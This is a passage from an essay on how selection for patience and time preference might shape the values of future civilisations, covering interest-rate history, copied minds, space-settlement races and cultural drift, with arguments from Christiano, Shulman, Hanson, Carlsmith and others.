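In their model, people can live off the land, which gives a steady income, or plant crops, which gives them less food now but more later. Suppose living off the land yields 2 units of food in each half of working life, while planting yields 1 unit in the first half and 8 in the second. People plant if they value the second half at more than 50 percent of the first. Everyone spends the same fixed share of their later income on children, so planters raise four times as many as people who live off the land. If the harvest doubles to 16 units, people plant if they value the second half at more than a third of the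 first, and planters raise eight times as many children. Children inherit their parents' patience, and the experience of successful planting increases it.

To test the model, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories farmers could have grown in each region's climate before industrialisation. They compared this with a modern index of how future-oriented each country's culture is. Countries with potential yields one standard deviation higher scored about half a standard deviation higher on the index. They also used the spread of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500, which raised potential yields in some places more than others. People today are more future-oriented in the places where yields rose more. Children of migrants showed a similar pattern based on their parents' country of origin, which suggests that families carry the trait with them.

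Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, doubt that such data can support these conclusions. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, so 87 countries provide much less evidence than 87 independent cases would. When they replaced crop yields with random numbers that had a similar geographical pattern, the original method found a significant effect 17 percent of the time rather than the expected 5 percent.

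They then re-ran one of Galor and Özak's main regressions with a fuller correction for geography. If crop yields had no effect, a link at least as strong as the one observed would appear about 15 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent in the original analysis. Only 2 of the 30 historical studies they re-examined remained significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove the effect, and they did not re-test the migrant results. In *Persistence*, a separate survey of the field, Voth (2020) concludes that the past has lasting effects despite these problems. But even if Galor and Özak are right, their data cannot show how much of the change came from patient people having more children and how much from people learning to wait.

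Stefanski and Trew make a more direct case for selection. Global real interest rates fell from 11 or 12 percent in the 14th century to 2 or 3 percent today. Economic growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. Under the simplest form of the interest-rate equation, these figures imply that people once discounted the future at more than 11 percent a year and now discount it at perhaps 1 percent.

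In Stefanski and Trew's model, families differ in patience. Patient parents have more children, because they put more weight on the enjoyment children will bring them later, and the children inherit their patience. Stefanski and Trew set the initial differences using a modern survey of preferences, and found that selection could explain most of the fall in interest rates. They argue that longer lives cannot explain the fall, since life expectancy hardly changed until the 19th century, and that changes in risk do not fit the pattern either.

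This account conflicts with Rogers' assumption that human time preferences reached equilibrium long before people began to lend at interest. If he was right, seven centuries of selection should have changed those preferences little, and interest rates must have fallen for some other reason. The evidence that patient people have more children comes mostly from the present, including surveys in Germany, Bangladesh and India. For earlier periods, Stefanski and Trew cite records showing that richer families around 1600 had more surviving children, but those families may have been lucky or well-born rather than patient.

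## What patience would imply for the values of future civilisations

Copied minds might take longer views than humans because they avoid the halving of genetic relatedness in each generation that Rogers traced to sexual reproduction. But his formula also includes a term for growth, which could make copied minds appear very impatient in a fast-growing economy.

### Copied minds in a fast-growing economy

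Rogers' formula reduces to the growth term, ρ, for an em that copies itself exactly. That term could be very large, because ems could multiply as fast as factories built computers for them.

Suppose the em population and the em economy both double every month. This is slower than the two-week doubling of output that Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, suggests might follow the next great economic transition. Twelve doublings a year make ρ equal to 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, or 830 percent a year. This illustration uses Rogers' formula and is not Hanson's estimate of how ems would discount.

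At that rate, a benefit one year away gets a weight of e^(−8.3), or about 1/4,096. An em with the discount rate that selection favours would refuse to give up one computer today for a thousand next year, an offer that a human who discounted at 2.4 percent would readily accept.

The em has a good reason to refuse. The whole economy grows 4,096-fold over the year, so an em that turned one computer into a thousand would end up with about a quarter of its original share. The em does not discount its share at all, so it values 1 percent of next year's economy as much as 1 percent of today's.

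If the em runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain, a month feels like 83 years, and the economy seems to grow by less than 1 percent a year. Per year of its own experience, the em then discounts the future more slowly than Rogers' humans do.

Monthly doubling could not last long. After about 22 years it would multiply the economy by 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once growth stops, the discount rate that selection favours falls to zero.

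### Would patient agents be altruists?

Rogers' formula measures benefits by their effect on descendants, but it does not specify what else a patient agent might want. Many writers fear that AIs which copy themselves quickly will compete so hard that they lose every value that does not help them spread. Beren Millidge described this worry in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued almost the opposite in 2013, saying that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and hold off rivals, whatever they ultimately want. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will not yield to someone who hopes to fill it with copies of himself. Both will expand first, so selection is unlikely to favour one goal much over the other.

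Christiano gave two reasons why this has not happened in nature. Animals cannot plan over centuries, so they evolved drives that make them multiply without planning. They also cannot pass on their aims intact, because each child grows up with values of its own. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, since new staff gradually pull them back towards the values of the wider population. Machine intelligence could remove both limits if its designers could choose the values of the next generation.

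People who care about the future would then gain influence by saving more, having more children and using their political power for distant ends. Christiano concluded that "what natural selection selects for is patience." He thought that people's wishes for the distant future were mostly altruistic, while their selfish wishes mostly concerned the near term and would lose influence. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term values might be ten times worse than his own but probably not a thousand times worse. He conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence.

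Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies to this argument premise by premise. He first grants that people who care about the future will gain influence, but points out that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics care about it too. To see which group would win, he uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is a group's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which the group spreads and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share rises whenever the group spreads faster than average.

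In one of Crawford's examples, altruists who care about the future start with 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The equation gives these shares:

| Time | Patient altruists | Patient fanatics | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
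| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

Patience wins here, just as Christiano predicted, but the altruists' share peaks at about 20 percent and then collapses.

Crawford doubts that any fanatical group could keep such a lead, because fanaticism tends to surge in times of fear and crisis. In another of his examples, altruists start with 5 percent and spread at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. The altruists overtake all ten groups, even though at any given time one of them is spreading faster than the altruists. Crawford concludes that nobody has a good way to predict which pattern will hold.

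He also questions whether patient people will gain influence. Altruists may hesitate to take drastic action because they worry about side effects and about being wrong, whereas a ruler who cares only about staying in power may change institutions in ways that last for centuries.

Patience can also be selfish. The research organisation Forethought agrees in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that saving and having children might favour altruists over time, but points out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that beings who expect to live for millennia will care about the long run for their own sake. Such beings might pay for research that also benefits later generations, but they would have less reason to provide for the unborn in other ways.

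Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand is an altruist, the share might be one in a hundred among people whose appetite for resources never runs out. By this estimate, altruists would be ten times as common among the people likely to shape the distant future, but still a small minority.

Selection through saving may also be too slow to matter. The thrifty fund that began with 1 percent of the joint wealth needed about 153 years to reach half. If people make lasting decisions about the future within a few decades, differences in saving will hardly affect those decisions. Forethought suggests that trade could work faster. Someone who discounts at 5 percent a year puts almost no value on a galaxy that will become usable in a thousand years, and should sell a claim to it for very little. Patient altruists could buy such claims now, although patient egoists and fanatics would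 bid for them too.

### Two civilisations and an expanding frontier

Altruists might still lose if their aims slowed them down. One reply is that they can compete now and pursue their aims later. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the first version of this reply.

In 2012 Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to create rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. A probe needs engines, fuel, factories and a vast store of technical knowledge, so an instruction to create happy lives later would add almost nothing to its weight. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow the first civilisation by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, it would fall behind by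 a hundredth of a light year, far less than chance delays would cause.

This race ends, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. If it went on forever, even a small handicap would be fatal. Shulman also expected computers to copy their instructions far more accurately than animals copy their genes, which would help the probes keep their original purpose.

Only agents with almost no time preference would follow the plan and wait ten billion years to create the lives they wanted. Even an agent that discounted the future by one part in a billion a year would value a benefit that far away at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today.

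Hanson's colonists live under harsher selection. He imagines a wave of settlement that has spread from Earth for hundreds of thousands of years, after technology has stopped improving. Colonists land at a star or another rich source of materials, build up industry and launch seeds, most of which fail, towards the next one. The fastest colonists always reach new territory first, so slower ways of life disappear from the leading edge. The colonists who remain there spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to each place after their seeds have left.

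A lineage that reserves some resources for other aims could lose this race, depending on how much it reserves. Suppose colonists cross 100,000 light years, about the width of our galaxy, in hops of ten light years. If a humane lineage leaves 0.1 percent fewer successors than its rivals at each hop, it shrinks relative to them by a factor of about 22,000 over the journey. If it leaves only one part in a million fewer, it shrinks by about 1 percent. Shulman's argument therefore works only if humane aims barely reduce the number of successors at each hop while the race lasts.

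Hanson's scenario is also less bleak behind the frontier. He assumes that defending a settled place takes far fewer resources than invading it, so even a few colonists who stay could hold it indefinitely. Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavours leaving such people behind, and what they want could be fairly arbitrary. They might eventually control most of the settled territory. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

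Shulman's strategy might not be able to compete with the "locust-like" agents that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* These agents value growth and consuming resources for their own sake, so they might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. A humane civilisation could copy them only by destroying what it hoped to use later.

Bargaining would not solve this problem, because locusts want to burn galaxies and so have no reason to agree to stop. Two civilisations that both want to use galaxies can make that agreement, since both gain. Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps for agents with good values, such as a refusal to lie or a need to protect fragile biological humans. He concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, even though enforcing them could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

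One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought Carlsmith had overstated the danger. The reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and if it does, locusts could not simply take territory from others. On that estimate, leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent. The estimate is a guess about the physics of wars nobody has fought, and Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people make such guesses.

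Patience can look like recklessness, as it does in locusts and frontier colonists. They act as if it mattered enormously how far their descendants eventually spread, but they care nothing for the places they leave behind.

### Would competition continue?

All these forecasts depend on the fourth premise, that competition lasts long enough for small differences to compound. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they gradually displaced the hunter-gatherers.

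Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. Each has different consequences for value drift, the change over generations in what the dominant agents want.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. Values would then depend on its leaders and institutions, and selection for patience could stop at whatever point it had reached. But the government would have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future. It would also have to act before rival colonists got too far away to control. Hanson thinks they could get that far once growth and innovation near Earth slow down.

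Strong coordination between independent powers could achieve something similar. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without any outside authority by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. Future powers might jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the others' engineering. In a 2015 contest linked to nuclear disarmament, programmers competed to write inspection software that looked correct but was secretly designed to give false results. If coordination worked, values could still drift in any direction the treaties allowed, and patient groups could gain by saving.

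The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let each group ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. With such protection, the values of different groups could drift apart instead of converging on those that compete best. Patience would still matter while groups were claiming empty territory, but much less afterwards. Assadi adds that people might have to consume less in the present to reach that safe position, so the impatient might never reach it.

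Assadi estimates the chance of an evolutionary future, assuming humanity survives, by multiplying the chances that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who puts these chances at 50, 60 and 50 percent gets 15 percent. The result is a minimum, because a world government or a treaty might exist and still fail to control competition. Getting below 1 percent would require being quite confident that at least one condition will hold.

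Values might also stop changing while competition continues. Assadi notes that advanced AI systems need not age or die, could use error correction to preserve their goals, and could restore an earlier version if those goals changed. Competition would then determine who owned what, but not what the owners wanted. The earlier this happened, the less time selection would have had to favour patience, and the more of today's mixture of values, including impatient ones, could last indefinitely.

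Accurate copying uses resources, however, and Carlsmith points out that agents who do not mind value drift can save them. Suppose a careful agent produces 1.9 successors per generation, and 99.9 percent of them share its values. A careless agent skips the checks and produces 2.2, of which 90 percent share its values. The careless agent still gains more like-minded successors, 1.98 against 1.90, and after a hundred generations it has nearly 70 times as many like-minded descendants as the careful agent. Its other successors keep introducing new values for selection to act on. If more efficient checks let the careful agent produce 2.1 successors, it would outcompete the careless agent, and values would stay nearly fixed.

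Selection also needs variety. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) argues that developers will try only a narrow range of the possible designs for AI minds, because computing is expensive and each new model builds on earlier ones. The first superintelligence would then probably resemble today's AI models. If so, the values of future civilisations would depend more on the values developers give those models and less on selection among widely different minds, at least at first.

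In his recent writing on cultural drift, Hanson considers what happens when selection becomes too weak. Humanity once had many small cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed those with harmful customs. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, they rarely die out, and their values change quickly. Hanson argues that they can therefore drift towards customs that make them less likely to survive, and his main example is falling birth rates.

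In a simple model, weak selection lets a culture's values drift far from those that would best help it survive. Suppose the values take a random step of one unit each generation. They typically stay about one unit from the values best for survival if selection corrects half of the accumulated error each generation, but about seven units away if it corrects only 1 percent. Patience could drift in the same way, so a rich and secure civilisation might become less concerned about the future for centuries.

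Hanson expects selection to return eventually, perhaps through insular religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about open societies. They argue that groups which cut themselves off to protect their beliefs become less competitive. The Amish are a difficult case for this argument because they have kept apart from the surrounding culture and still grown rapidly.
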